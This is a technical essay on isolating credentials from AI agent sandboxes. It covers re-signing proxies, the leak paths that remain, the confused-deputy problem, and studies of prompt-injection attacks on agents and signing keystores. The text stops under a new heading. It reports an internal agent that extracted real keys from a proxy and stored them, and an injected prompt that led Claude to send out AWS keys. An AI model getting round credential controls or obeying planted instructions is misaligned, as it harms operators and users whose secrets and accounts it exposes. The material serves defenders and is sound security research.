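A presigned URL has its signature in the query string, and a program can create one without contacting AWS. The proxy therefore has no request to re-sign when the agent creates a link. For example, the agent might upload a report to S3, generate a link with the placeholder key, and send it to a colleague. Creating the link produces no error, but AWS rejects the signature when the colleague opens it, because the colleague's browser isn't behind the proxy.

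If code in the sandbox opens a presigned URL itself, the proxy may at least recognize it. Varlock blocks the request with a specific message. Aembit doesn't support presigned URLs either, and tells developers to generate them with AWS credentials obtained separately.

Links from outside the sandbox cause a different failure. Suppose a colleague sends the agent a valid presigned URL for a file in S3. The URL already has a signature in its query string, and S3 rejects requests that have both that and an Authorization header. A proxy that signed every S3 request by adding this header would therefore break a working link.

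An operator who needs presigned URLs can have a program outside the sandbox create them, such as a function the model can call. The function can check which file the agent wants to share and limit how long the link lasts. But if it returns the link to the agent, it puts a secret in the sandbox. Anyone who has the URL can use it until it expires, much like a bearer token that permits only one specific request.

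Envoy can also put signatures in the query string, but it adds them to requests it is about to forward, so the sandbox doesn't receive them. These signatures last five seconds by default and an hour at most. Envoy's documentation recommends keeping this period as short as practical to limit replays.

### Custom endpoints, clocks and retries

Companies often reach AWS through a private address, a tunnel or a load balancer, so the host the proxy connects to may differ from the host AWS requires in the signature. *AWS SigV4 Proxy* has a separate option for each. In one of its examples, the proxy connects to port 4443 on the developer's computer, where a tunnel leads to a private search service, but signs for `eu-west-1.es.amazonaws.com`. The example also turns off certificate checks, presumably because the certificate doesn't match the local address. That is a poor setting to copy, because without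 those checks the proxy would send signed requests to any server that took the tunnel's place.

Re-signing reduces problems caused by wrong clocks. AWS rejects requests with old timestamps, and a sandbox paused overnight may resume with the wrong time. Both Envoy and Jaggars' code replace the client's timestamp with the proxy's, so only the proxy's clock has to be right. Some AWS libraries respond to a timestamp error by correcting their clock offset and trying again, but this doesn't help if the proxy's clock is wrong, because the proxy replaces the corrected timestamp with its own.

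The new timestamp also means AWS's time limit no longer applies to requests inside the sandbox. A program there could record a request to delete a file and send it again a week later, and the proxy would sign it as a new request.

Retries by the client need no special treatment, because each attempt passes through the proxy and gets a fresh signature. Retries by the proxy are harder. Envoy may add headers on a second attempt, so it lets operators exclude those headers from the signature. A proxy that waits several minutes before retrying has to sign the request again, or the timestamp may be too old. If the proxy streamed the body, it can't retry on its own, because it no longer has the data.

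### Other signature schemes

During the review of Jaggars' patch, another OpenShell developer asked whether the new settings would ever apply outside AWS. Jaggars replied that other services might use the general signing setting, but the service name was almost certainly specific to AWS. Jaggars also proposed a system of add-ons that could handle requests in different ways.

Re-signing works for any scheme, not just AWS's, in which the proxy can find the old signature, rebuild the exact text that the service will check, and put a new signature in the right place. This is difficult because each scheme has its own rules for that text. Even within AWS, S3 encodes paths differently from other services, and Varlock uses AWS's own signing library to handle this.

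| Scheme | What the proxy must know besides the key |
|---|---|
| SigV4 | Region, service, how the client sends the body, and S3's path rules |
| SigV4A | Permitted regions, and how to derive the private key |
| S3-compatible storage | The same as for SigV4, plus the company's host names |
| HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard | Which parts the service wants signed, the key's identifier, the algorithm, and any time limit or single-use number |
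| Google service accounts | Permitted scopes and the token's expiry time |

Varlock's list of compatible storage includes Backblaze, Wasabi, MinIO and Google Cloud Storage's interoperability mode. A proxy that already supports S3 needs little more than a host name to support each of them.

Single-use numbers are harder to handle. If the client generates the number, the proxy can generate another. If the service issues it, the proxy has to pass on the right number and avoid signing with it twice. A signature inside the message, such as one that is part of a payment order, is harder still, because the proxy would have to understand the document's format to re-sign it, and every new format would need new code.

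With Google's APIs, the proxy doesn't have to sign each request. LangSmith keeps the Google service account's private key outside the sandbox and uses it to get an access token. The proxy then adds the token to requests as it would any bearer token, without reading or hashing their bodies. A leaked token is more dangerous than a leaked signature, but it expires. Google's client libraries still fail in this setup because they look for credentials in places where LangSmith doesn't put a placeholder, so the agent has to use the gcloud command-line tool or send requests directly.

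Some services let developers use an API key instead of signing requests. AWS offers one as an alternative to SigV4 for programs that use Anthropic's software library with its AWS service, and recommends it for local development and scripts. The proxy can inject this key without re-signing the request, so the operator avoids problems with regions, chunks and clocks. However, the proxy must then protect a secret that appears in every request.

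### The signing oracle

Re-signing keeps the key away from the agent but still lets the agent get requests signed, which is almost as useful as having the key. A proxy that signs whatever the agent sends is a signing oracle, and the agent can use it to do everything the key permits for as long as the proxy keeps signing its requests.

*AWS SigV4 Proxy* is nearly a pure signing oracle. It listens for unencrypted requests, and its options don't include any check on who sends them or what they do. Any program that can reach the port can use the AWS account, even without a key or signing code. That may be acceptable on a server that runs one trusted application, but it is riskier beside an agent that installs untrusted packages.

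Agent sandboxes add checks before signing a request, but some check more than others. OpenShell can limit signing to certain programs, methods and paths, as in the Bedrock policy. NVIDIA's example policies for S3 and STS instead allow full access to the host, and for STS that includes calls that return new working keys. Varlock's plugin can limit the region and service. LangSmith's AWS rule doesn't accept path or header conditions, so the role's permissions determine what the agent can do on the supported hosts. LangChain warns that an agent whose sandbox has a read-only view of an S3 bucket can still write to the bucket through S3's API if the role permits it.

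A proxy that forwards the signed request is safer than a service that returns the signature to the caller, as ssh-agent does. The signature goes straight to AWS, so code in the sandbox can't take it and use it from another computer. An attacker therefore has to keep working through the sandbox, where the operator can log each request and stop the session. But AWS can't distinguish a request the user wanted from one an attacker planted, because the proxy's signature is just as valid on an upload to a stranger's bucket as on an upload to the user's own.

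## How the secret can still get out

The usual case for credential isolation fits in one sentence: the agent never holds the secret, so it can't leak it. The first half of that sentence is about where the operator put one secret. The second half also depends on what else is in the sandbox, where the proxy sends the secret, and what comes back. The full argument needs five premises:

1. Nothing else in the sandbox contains the secret, or another credential that is just as useful.
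2. The proxy sends the secret only to the right host.
3. That host doesn't send the secret back.
4. No response contains new credentials.
5. The proxy and the secret store have no flaws that would give the secret away.

If all five hold, code in the sandbox can't obtain a working credential, though it can still misuse one through the proxy. Any one of them can fail on its own, and the failure is easy to miss because the agent's tools keep working normally.

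### Credentials nobody put in the sandbox

Cloud companies supply ambient credentials through a metadata service, at an address that works only from the server itself. Any program on the server can request temporary credentials for the server's role. This suits ordinary software because nobody has to install or replace keys by hand.

Ambient credentials undermine isolation when a sandbox runs on an AWS server with an attached role and can reach the metadata service. Even if the operator has replaced every key with a placeholder, a package that the agent installs can request real AWS credentials, which work from any computer until they expire. Their permissions depend on the role, which someone probably chose for the server's own work, such as starting sandboxes or reading customers' files. If the role can also read the secret store, the ambient credentials give an attacker more access than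 the isolated secret would.

Operators can block the metadata address from the sandbox, and can give the server a role with few permissions in case the block fails. But the proxy runs outside the sandbox and may be able to reach the address on the agent's behalf. NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, lists a flaw of this kind in the AI gateway of MLflow, an open-source tool for managing machine learning models. MLflow already had a check that blocks internal addresses, but the gateway didn't use it, so any logged-in user, even one with a read-only account, could reach those addresses through the gateway and perhaps obtain its server's cloud credentials. A proxy that refuses to connect to private addresses, as LangSmith's normally does, avoids the problem.

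The company that provides the sandbox may also leave a credential in it. According to Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026), the company, which runs sandboxes for developers, learned on April 9, 2026 that its sandboxes kept in memory the API credential a developer had used to connect. In the default setup, anyone who could run commands in the sandbox could read it and act as the account that had launched the sandbox. Custom sandboxes without administrator rights were not affected, and Daytona fixed the rest the same day. An operator listing the secrets a task requires could easily forget this credential, because the task doesn't use it. But a platform credential can be as useful to a thief as the isolated secrets, since it may let the thief choose where the platform sends them.

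Moving a key to a proxy doesn't delete or disable old copies in startup files and workspaces, like those in Maiti's audit, so the key can still leak from them. An operator who adopts isolation should therefore put a newly issued key in the store and revoke the old one, so that any key left in a forgotten backup no longer works.

### Sending the secret to the wrong host

A proxy that replaces placeholders for any destination offers little protection. LiteLLM, which makes a gateway for AI models, learned this from a coding agent it had built for its own engineers. In *How we built a background agent to cover 30% of our backlog*, Dholakia and Jaffer report that the agent got real keys out of an early version of the company's proxy and saved them in its memory. The company then bound each credential to one host. Dholakia and Jaffer mention no attacker, and an agent may treat a missing key as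 an obstacle to its task and look for a way around it.

Binding a secret to a wildcard pattern is less safe than binding it to an exact hostname, because whoever controls any matching name can receive the secret. In Docker's patterns, `*.example.com` matches names with one extra part, such as `api.example.com`, and `**.example.com` matches names with any number of extra parts. This is harmless if one company runs everything under `example.com`, but dangerous if the company lets customers publish pages on their own subdomains or has abandoned a subdomain that a stranger can now claim. A single service often uses several hosts, which makes wildcards convenient, but even six names take only a minute to list. Docker, for example, sends a stored GitHub token to six hosts, including `api.github.com` and `gist.github.com`.

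A broad host pattern exposes less when the proxy re-signs requests. NVIDIA's example policy for S3 covers `*.s3.us-east-1.amazonaws.com`, which includes the buckets of every AWS customer in that region. A request to another customer's bucket may do damage, but it doesn't contain the secret access key.

A secret can also leak through a redirect, which is a reply that sends the client to another address. If the proxy follows the redirect itself and includes the secret in the new request, the service controls where the secret goes. Web libraries commonly drop the Authorization header when a redirect leads to another host, but they may keep a key in another header. If a program in the sandbox follows the redirect instead, the new request passes through the proxy, which withholds the secret unless the new host is on its list of allowed hosts. The proxy should therefore return redirects to the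 client or repeat the host check before following each one.

A secret can also leak if its approved destination is changed. If an updated third-party kit needs hosts that the user hasn't approved, Docker asks for approval again. On November 30, 2026, Endor Labs disclosed a flaw that defeated this safeguard. According to its *CVE-2026-136998*, the author of a malicious kit could get a developer's approval once, then release an update that sent the developer's real Anthropic, OpenAI or GitHub key to an attacker. Searching the sandbox for secrets would not have revealed the leak, because it happened at the proxy. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0. Anyone who can change a binding in the store without supplying the secret can redirect the secret in much the same way.

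### Services that repeat the secret

A bearer token is part of the request, so the service that receives it can put it in the reply. Some test services deliberately return every header they receive so that developers can see what their programs send. A debugging page left on by mistake, or an error page that quotes the failed request, may also return the token. Keys in URLs are probably more exposed than keys in headers, because services often repeat a URL, for instance in a link to the next page of results.

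A service that echoes a request in its reply can expose a bearer token, which is the whole credential, but not an AWS secret access key, because the request contains only a signature made with that key. If the service echoes the whole signed request, a thief can replay it for a few minutes but can't sign new ones. The reply might also contain a session token, which is useless without the secret that goes with it.

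E2B's *Secrets & Identity* tells developers to inject credentials only into requests to destinations they trust, because a destination could include the credential in its response to the sandbox. Checking that a host belongs to the right company is not enough, since one of its pages may repeat what it receives.

Some proxies search each response for the secret and put the placeholder back before the sandbox receives it, which is called scrubbing. According to Varlock's documentation, its proxy searches only uncompressed text and skips bodies larger than 2 MB. It recognizes only exact copies, so it misses a secret that the service has escaped, shortened or re-encoded. It also skips partial downloads, because replacing the secret with text of a different length would shift the byte positions that the client needs to reassemble the file. Varlock considers it rare for real services to repeat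 credentials in their responses, but advises users to assume that an agent can recover a secret from any host that does.

A more thorough proxy could decompress every response and hold it until it had searched the whole body. This would slow down large downloads and interrupt streamed replies, such as the output of a language model, and it would still miss copies of the secret in forms it wasn't built to look for. Scrubbing responses helps when a service repeats a token by accident, but it achieves little when an attacker runs the service and so already has the token.

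### Replies that contain new credentials

Some requests return new credentials. When a user logs in to an app through OAuth, the app exchanges a one-time code for an access token and often a refresh token. Both come back in the response body, so if the app runs in the sandbox, the real tokens enter it unless the proxy intervenes. Scrubbing doesn't help, because the service has just created the tokens and the proxy doesn't yet have their values to search for.

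For several agents, including Claude Code and Codex, Docker runs the login on the user's computer and gives the sandbox a dummy value. A kit's author can opt out with a setting called passthrough, which sends the real token response into the sandbox. Docker warns that this reduces isolation. The setting presumably exists for programs that must read the token themselves, perhaps to find out which user it belongs to.

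A user can lose the protection even if nobody chose passthrough. Docker's proxy doesn't manage OAuth logins for third-party agents, including kits that extend a supported agent, and copying the original agent's OAuth settings into the kit doesn't change this. If the user logs in from inside the sandbox, the real token stays there. Someone who adds a small extension to a supported agent could reasonably expect the login to work as before. Docker recommends using a stored API key instead, where the service offers one.

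AWS STS has an operation with the same effect, AssumeRole, which returns temporary credentials for a role. Re-signing makes it work from the sandbox. NVIDIA's example STS policy for OpenShell allows full access to the STS host.

1. A program in the sandbox asks STS for a role's credentials and signs the request with the placeholder key.
2. The proxy discards the signature and signs the request with the real key.
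3. STS accepts the signature and confirms that the owner of the real key may assume the role.
4. STS replies with a new access key ID, a new secret access key and a session token.
5. The proxy passes the reply to the sandbox.

The proxy keeps the original secret access key hidden throughout this exchange, and an echo can't leak it. But the sandbox now has a full set of working credentials, including a new secret access key that arrived in plain text. These credentials are valid for an hour by default, and anyone who copies them can sign requests on another computer, where the proxy's rules and logs don't apply.

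How much this matters depends on which roles the real key can assume. If it can't assume any, STS rejects the request. If it can assume a role with wide permissions, the temporary credentials could grant more access than the key the operator isolated.

The safest policy gives the agent no access to STS. An agent rarely needs it, because OpenShell's gateway can call AssumeRole itself and send the new credentials to the proxy, so they never enter the sandbox. If the agent needs some other STS operation, a rule about methods and paths can't separate AssumeRole from harmless calls, because STS requests normally name the operation in their parameters and not in the path. The operator can instead deny AssumeRole in the AWS permissions of the real identity. A proxy could also treat the reply as Docker treats an OAuth login, keeping the new credentials and returning placeholders, but it would then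 have to track which placeholder stands for which set of credentials and re-sign later requests with the matching set.

Login services are the most obvious source of new credentials, but other APIs return them too. Many companies let customers create API keys through their API, and a secret store with a read operation returns secrets to any caller with permission. An ordinary download can also contain a credential. If the isolated GitHub token gives access to private repositories, the agent can read any key that a colleague hardcoded in one of them. Proxy rules that protect the GitHub token don't prevent this, because the leaked key is a different credential.

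### The Corvic experiment

Kenney and colleagues ran the origin-binding test in Corvic Security Vault as part of a wider study that bears on several of these premises. On September 27, 2026, they ran two experiments in the product's sandbox, one with only a GitHub connector and the other with only a connector for FRED, the Federal Reserve's economic data service. Before running anything, they wrote down what each probe should find.

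The 16 scored probes cover seven domains. Five probes test whether the credential is injected only for the bound host. Two probes cover each of five other domains: the process environment, files, requests to unrelated services, whether the calling program can see the credential, and cloud metadata. The last probe checks that an authorized request works.

Code in the sandbox found 20 environment variables, none with a name or value that resembled a secret. It could read the system file that lists a process's environment, but that file contained no credentials. None of 12 common locations for credential files existed. A request the code prepared for GitHub had no Authorization header. The code also tried to get ambient credentials from the AWS and Google metadata services, but both attempts timed out after six seconds. Kenney and colleagues note that the timeouts show the code couldn't reach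 the services during that run, but don't prove that it never could.

The authenticated request to GitHub was the positive control, and the calls to OpenAI's API and to three services that repeat request headers were the negative controls. A proxy that attached the GitHub token to every outgoing request would have failed the negative controls.

All 16 probes gave the expected result. Kenney and colleagues counted the failed FRED request, which had the key in the wrong place, as a functional fault in the connector rather than as a security result. That is fair, but it means GitHub is the only service for which they confirmed that injection works.

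The results support the premises that nothing else in the sandbox carries a secret and that the proxy sends a secret only to the right host. They don't show whether the right host might send it back, because no probe involved a bound host that repeats a token. The header-repeating services were unrelated hosts that should never have received one. Besides redirects and DNS rebinding, Kenney and colleagues left out hostile or compromised destinations and the capture of tokens during an OAuth refresh. They also did not verify the vault's encryption, its separation of customers, or its controls on administrators.

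Every author works for the company that sells the product. They disclose the failed connector and describe the study as small and purposive, but because they chose the probes, the 16 passes are better evidence that the product works as designed than that it withstands an attacker.

The paper also rates eight threats before and after the vault. Each score is the likelihood times the impact, each rated from 1 to 5.

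| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential goes to the wrong host | 20 | 4 |
| Code finds a credential in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |
| Connector has too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Thief replays a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Logs or errors leak a credential | 16 | 8 |
| Connector has the wrong settings | 9 | 6 |

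Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are expert judgments, not measurements. Several concern risks the experiment didn't test, such as leaks through logs and the replay of stolen tokens. The low score for pasted secrets is based on the assumption that people will use connectors once they have them, but a vault can't stop anyone from pasting a key into a chat.

The paper states that excessive permissions and indirect prompt injection moved least. Its own scores support only half of that claim, since prompt injection fell by 13 points and wrong settings by just 3. Excessive permissions and prompt injection do have the highest remaining scores, which makes sense because a vault doesn't narrow what a token permits, and an injected instruction can still steer the agent among the permitted actions. Kenney and colleagues propose running an established prompt-injection benchmark against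 a system with a vault, which would replace at least one of these guessed scores with a measurement.

### Flaws in the proxy and the store

LiteLLM's main product gives some idea of what happens when the proxy itself is flawed. It is a gateway between a company's programs and more than 100 AI model providers. Programs log in to the gateway, which adds the provider's key and forwards the request, so it acts as both store and proxy, although companies also use it for budgets, monitoring and much else.

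Two flaws that became public in 2026 exposed the LiteLLM gateway's keys in different ways. *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes an injection flaw in a database query. It let an outsider read the gateway's database without logging in, and perhaps change it, and so gain access to the credentials that the gateway manages. The entry rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and LiteLLM fixed it in version 1.83.7. Dholakia and Jaffer write in *Security Update* that the practical effect depends on who could reach the gateway over the network and what its database contained. Security Affairs, a news site, reported that attackers exploited the flaw 36 hours after its disclosure, which is less time than many companies take to install an update.

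Encryption may have limited the damage for some operators. According to Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM*, the gateway encrypts the provider keys in its database but keeps the decryption key on its own server. An attacker who can read only the database may therefore get provider keys they can't use, while one who takes over the server can decrypt them all and also gets any tool and agent tokens the gateway holds.

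The other flaw appeared in September. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026), any logged-in user could make the gateway send its provider keys to a server that the user controlled. LiteLLM fixed this in versions 1.88.6 and 1.96.2. The flaw's severity score is only 6.5 (medium), in part because the attacker needs an account. But a sandboxed agent already has one, because the operator gives it an account to use the gateway. For credential isolation, this flaw is therefore at least as serious as the one with the higher score, since it lets an agent that is only allowed to use a key obtain the key itself, which isolation is meant to prevent.

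An earlier version of the gateway had a flaw of the same kind. OSV's *GHSA-g26j-5385-hhw3* (2024) records that it could send a company's OpenAI key to a host of the user's choosing. The 2026 entry attributes the later flaw to incomplete checks on what users could put in a request. Such checks must cover every way a request might change the destination. A design that stores the destination with the secret, and lets no request alter it, has far fewer cases to cover.

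A proxy can also leak credentials through its logs. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported that a bug in certain custom configurations had written plain-text Authorization headers to the gateway's logs. Administrators could see the headers in spending records, and anyone with access to monitoring data could see them too. These logs are outside the sandbox, but many companies let agents read monitoring data to investigate faults, and such an agent could have found the headers.

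An attacker can get into some gateways without exploiting a flaw in the code. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the cloud security company Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that 9.6%, or about 295, either accepted the default administrator key or required no login. The scan couldn't include gateways on private networks, but a default key is dangerous there too, because a company's own agents can often reach them.

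The disclosures above don't show that LiteLLM is much worse than its rivals. Wiz finds it in about a third of cloud environments, so researchers and thieves have more to gain from studying it, and a little-used proxy with no published flaws may just have had fewer people examining its code. After the disclosures, the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed LiteLLM's code, and LiteLLM announced more fixes. Fixes for the most severe flaws would go first to a private registry, so that attackers couldn't learn from a public fix before customers had installed it.

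### Many secrets in one place

Credential isolation moves secrets from many sandboxes into one store. The sidecar in Maiti's design, for example, holds keys for Anthropic, GitHub, Google Cloud and the project tracker Linear.

Suppose each of *n* sandboxes holds a different key, and an attacker breaks into any given sandbox with probability *p* in a year. The expected number of stolen keys is *np*. If a single store holds all *n* keys instead, and an attacker breaks into it with probability *q*, the expected number is *nq*. Keeping the keys in one store therefore reduces the expected loss whenever *q* is smaller than *p*. This seems likely for a simple proxy, because a sandbox runs unreviewed code and reads text from strangers, while the proxy runs one program that its owner can inspect. It is less obvious for a gateway with as many features as LiteLLM.

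The gain is larger when the sandboxes hold copies of the same key, because breaking into any one of them exposes it. If *p* is 1% and break-ins are independent, the chance that at least one of thirty sandboxes leaks the key is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

Keeping every key in one store makes the worst case worse. To steal every key from separate sandboxes, an attacker has to break into all of them, but one successful attack on the store is enough. Even a suspected break-in is disruptive. In June 2024, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and apps, disclosed that someone had gained unauthorized access to secrets that its users had stored for their apps, and advised those affected to replace them. Although the disclosure doesn't establish that anyone took or used every secret, as Kenney and colleagues point out, the users had to act as if someone had.

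*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the October 2026 attack on LiteLLM to a key leaked in May. The company had accidentally published a configuration file in a public repository, and the file contained the master key to a deployment of its agent platform. LiteLLM removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but never revoked it. On October 10, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and took the GitHub token that agents used to submit code changes. The token belonged to an owner of the company's GitHub organization, and nobody had restricted its permissions, so it gave the attacker control of all the company's repositories. From those repositories, the attacker obtained two engineers' tokens and tokens for several internal systems.

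On October 21 the attacker used this access to publish a version of LiteLLM that stole credentials from the computers where people installed it. The package was available for about two hours, and Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000 (cited in Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within four and a half hours of its release, the attacker was trying stolen AWS credentials. By October 26 no affected organization had publicly confirmed a breach.

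No agent had to leak anything for this to happen, and hiding the GitHub token perfectly from every agent on the platform would not have stopped someone with the master key. The damage was also greater because the token carried an owner's rights, which submitting code changes doesn't require.

Operators can limit what one break-in exposes by giving each project or customer a separate store, though they then have more stores to maintain. If they keep the decryption key on a different machine from the encrypted secrets, a thief needs to obtain both. The proxy can also hold credentials that expire within an hour, so a stolen copy soon stops working, but whatever the proxy uses to renew them still needs protection.

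A central store makes the cleanup easier. After the October attack, Wang writes, LiteLLM began revoking every token for every internal system and vendor platform. A company can do this quickly if it has a list of its credentials and the services that issued them. If the keys are scattered through startup files and old workspaces, it has to find them first, while the thief may already be using them.

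## Misuse of a credential the agent cannot read

Even if the real key never leaves the proxy, code in the sandbox can still send requests for the proxy to authenticate. An attacker who controls that code can therefore use the key without having it. The developers of dvergr, an agent system that keeps keys out of its sandbox, call this the "use-not-read" residual.

### Theft and misuse

An attacker can misuse a credential without stealing it, by getting a program that has access to it to send a harmful request. Stealing the credential gives the attacker a copy that works from any computer, even after the sandbox is gone. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026), a study of agents that pass work to one another, treats theft and misuse as separate threats because they call for different measures. A token that works only from one machine is useless to a thief elsewhere, but it doesn't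 prevent that machine from sending a harmful request.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine setup work, and the employee gave it to Claude Code. One step told the agent to read the file where AWS tools keep their keys, encode the contents and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. If the keys had been isolated, the server would have received a placeholder. But the prompt could instead have told the agent to delete the files in a storage bucket, and a re-signing proxy would have signed the request.

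| | Stolen key | Key misused through the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| How long the attacker can act | Until the key expires or someone revokes it | While a session has access to the key |
| Where the requests come from | Any computer | The sandbox, through the proxy |
| What the attacker can do | Anything the key permits | Only what both the key and the proxy's rules permit |
| Where the operator can look for it | The service's records | The service's records and the proxy's log |
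| How the operator stops it | Revoke the key and replace it everywhere | Stop the session or detach the key from it |

These gains matter most when many agents share a key, because the operator can cut off one agent without interrupting the others. But a short session doesn't always limit the damage. A single request can delete a repository, and nobody can recall a file an attacker has downloaded. The attack may also continue in later sessions, since many agents save notes or memory files that persist between sessions. Anthropic warns that a malicious instruction saved there takes effect again each time the agent starts.

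The log helps only if someone can recognize the harmful request in it. According to Anthropic, when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log records only a successful, authorized call.

Misuse can also give the attacker access that outlasts the session. If a GitHub token has broad enough permissions, an agent can invite the attacker's account to collaborate on a private repository without any secret entering the sandbox. The attacker then uses their own login, so stopping the session or revoking the token doesn't remove their access.

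### Hardy's compiler

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it by someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics in a file there, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

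Hardy found it hard to say what the compiler should have checked. A check for the billing file's name would have missed other sensitive files. A ban on writing to SYSX would have blocked users with a good reason to write there. The directory also didn't have that name when the programmers wrote the code. The code was correct until someone gave the compiler its extra permission. To foresee the problem, that person would have had to examine every case where the compiler wrote a file.

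Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission over SYSX, and no way to specify to the operating system which one to use. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and authorize its use. A user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but could not give it one for the billing file because the user had none. GNU's *confused deputy* states that the problem can arise when designating a resource is separate from authorizing its use.

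Credential isolation separates them deliberately. The agent designates a resource by writing an address, and the proxy authorizes the request by adding a key.

| At Tymshare | In an isolated sandbox |
|---|---|
| User who named the billing file | Attacker who planted an instruction |
| Compiler | Agent and proxy |
| Permission to write in SYSX | Real key |
| Operating system | Service that receives the request |
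| Billing file | Any data or account that the key can reach |

The agent and the proxy are both deputies, but an attacker has to mislead only the agent, because the proxy will authenticate the agent's request as usual. Hardy's compiler had separate code for its two kinds of output, so a programmer could have marked which authority each one needed. An agent, however, reads the user's request and a stranger's text in the same context, and no line of code separates the work it does for the user from the work it does for the stranger.

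Like the compiler, a harmless program can become dangerous when someone gives it a new permission. Suppose a script downloads every link in a document and publishes a summary. Without credentials, it can read only public pages. If the operator then tells the proxy to overwrite the authentication header on every request to GitHub, the script can read private files and publish their contents. Requiring the script to send a placeholder for the proxy to replace would prevent this accident, but not a deliberate attack.

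### What a valid signature proves

Signing doesn't solve the confused deputy problem, because a signature depends only on the key and the request. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete an old report, and in another session the agent follows an instruction on a web page to delete the same report. The two requests can be identical except for their timestamps, so AWS can't use the signatures to distinguish the deletion the user asked for from the one the web page caused.

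When the proxy re-signs a request with its key, the signature identifies the proxy as the signer. The operator could add a signed header that states each request's purpose, but if the agent writes the header, the proxy will sign it whether or not the purpose is true. The agent's original signature doesn't prove that the agent made the request, because any program in the sandbox can sign with the placeholder key.

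After an incident, AWS's records will attribute the deletion to the customer's identity, and the signature can't help the customer show that an attacker caused it. Any evidence of the attack will be in what the agent read before the deletion.

### A signing key in hardware

In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) tested how much misuse remains when a key can't leave its store. In their system, an agent calls a tool to have documents and code changes signed, and a hardware keystore signs them and returns only the signature. They assume an attacker can influence the agent through the content it reads or the tool descriptions of a malicious MCP server. They don't consider attacks on the operating system's kernel or physical attacks on the keystore.

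A request must pass through five layers:

1. **Registration.** Only an agent that the operator has registered can open a session.
2. **Session.** An encrypted token records the user's exact request before the agent reads anything from outside. It also sets an expiry time and a maximum number of signatures.
3. **Fixed rules.** A program checks the tool, the number of signatures and, if the operator has registered the hash of a document, whether the document to be signed has the same hash. It also checks whether the session has taken in outside content.
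4. **Judgment.** A small language model compares the user's request with details of the proposed signature, such as the file's name and size. A person must then approve the request if the model is unsure, if the session contains outside content, or if the operator registered no hash.
5. **Hardware.** The keystore signs the document.

The hash check gives the firmest protection, but the operator has to know the document in advance. An operator who has reviewed a patch and only wants the agent to apply it can register the patch's hash, and the system will refuse to sign anything else. If the agent is supposed to find and fix a bug itself, the patch doesn't exist yet, so a person has to approve the signature later.

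For the main test, Sambrook and Sovio took their attack text from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. They combined three tasks with four attacks and ran each combination four times on three models, first without the protections and then with them. In the protected runs, the operator had registered the hash of the right document.

| Attacker's goal | Runs | Successes without protection | Successes with protection |
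|---|---|---|---|
| Get a different file signed | 72 | 16 | 0 |
| Get another file signed before the real task | 36 | 2 | 0 |
| Read the private key | 36 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 144 | 26 | 0 |

The unprotected runs are the most useful for judging credential isolation. In the 108 runs where the attacker wanted a signature, the keystore held the key even without the other protections, but the attacker still succeeded 18 times. In the runs where the attacker tried to read the key, the unprotected version kept it in an ordinary file, while the keystore version had no such file.

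The success rates don't predict how often attacks work on ordinary agents, because the system prompt told the models to follow every instruction. Sambrook and Sovio also left out a fourth model, against which only one attack in 48 succeeded. The zeros are largely a result of the design, since a file with the wrong hash can't pass the check. They are evidence that the program works as intended, though these tests used a software emulator of a keystore. The researchers separately confirmed that the program works with a physical security chip.

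With the protections in place, the models completed all 20 of the legitimate tasks they attempted. All 80 direct attacks on the session layer failed, including replayed logins and altered tokens.

Malicious tool descriptions gave similar results. Attacks from MCPTox, a public collection, succeeded in 37% to 48% of attempts against general-purpose tools but in 3% to 9% when adapted to signing tools. Three attacks written for the signing tools succeeded in 9 of 9 runs on one model, 8 of 9 on another and none on the third. The hash check stopped all of these attacks.

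The guarantee is deterministic only when there is a hash to compare. In one test, the user asked the agent to process an inbox and sign whatever needed signing. Without protection, the attacks succeeded in 26 of 30 runs on one model and all 30 on another. With protection, none succeeded, but only because signing required human approval. The judging model had approved all 264 signing calls.

In that test, however, nobody answered the approval requests, and the system treats silence as refusal. In the legitimate inbox task, the test program approved requests automatically. The experiment therefore shows that the system asks for approval, but not that a person would recognize the attack. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts accumulated. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so 93% isn't an error rate,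 but an attacker's request would arrive among many that deserve approval.

Sambrook and Sovio also tested the judging model without the hash check or human approval. The user asked for a signature on `contract.txt`, and the attacker tried to substitute another file. When that file was named `appendix_b.txt`, the judge reduced successful attacks from 54 of 60 to none. When it was named `contract_v2_final_approved.txt`, the judge blocked nothing, and 44 of 60 attacks succeeded, compared with 45 without the judge. The judge receives the file name but not the document's contents. This protects it from instructions hidden in the contents, but an attacker can influence the file name.

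The design suits occasional, valuable signatures better than the constant requests an AWS tool makes. The judge adds about a second to each request, and a single copy handled fewer than one request per second. When 20 agents shared the physical chip, 67 of 100 signing calls failed, nearly all because sessions expired while waiting. The operator must also keep the agent's key separate from the one that ordinary Git and SSH tools use. Otherwise, an agent with a shell could get signatures through those tools and bypass every check.

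### A payout to the wrong account

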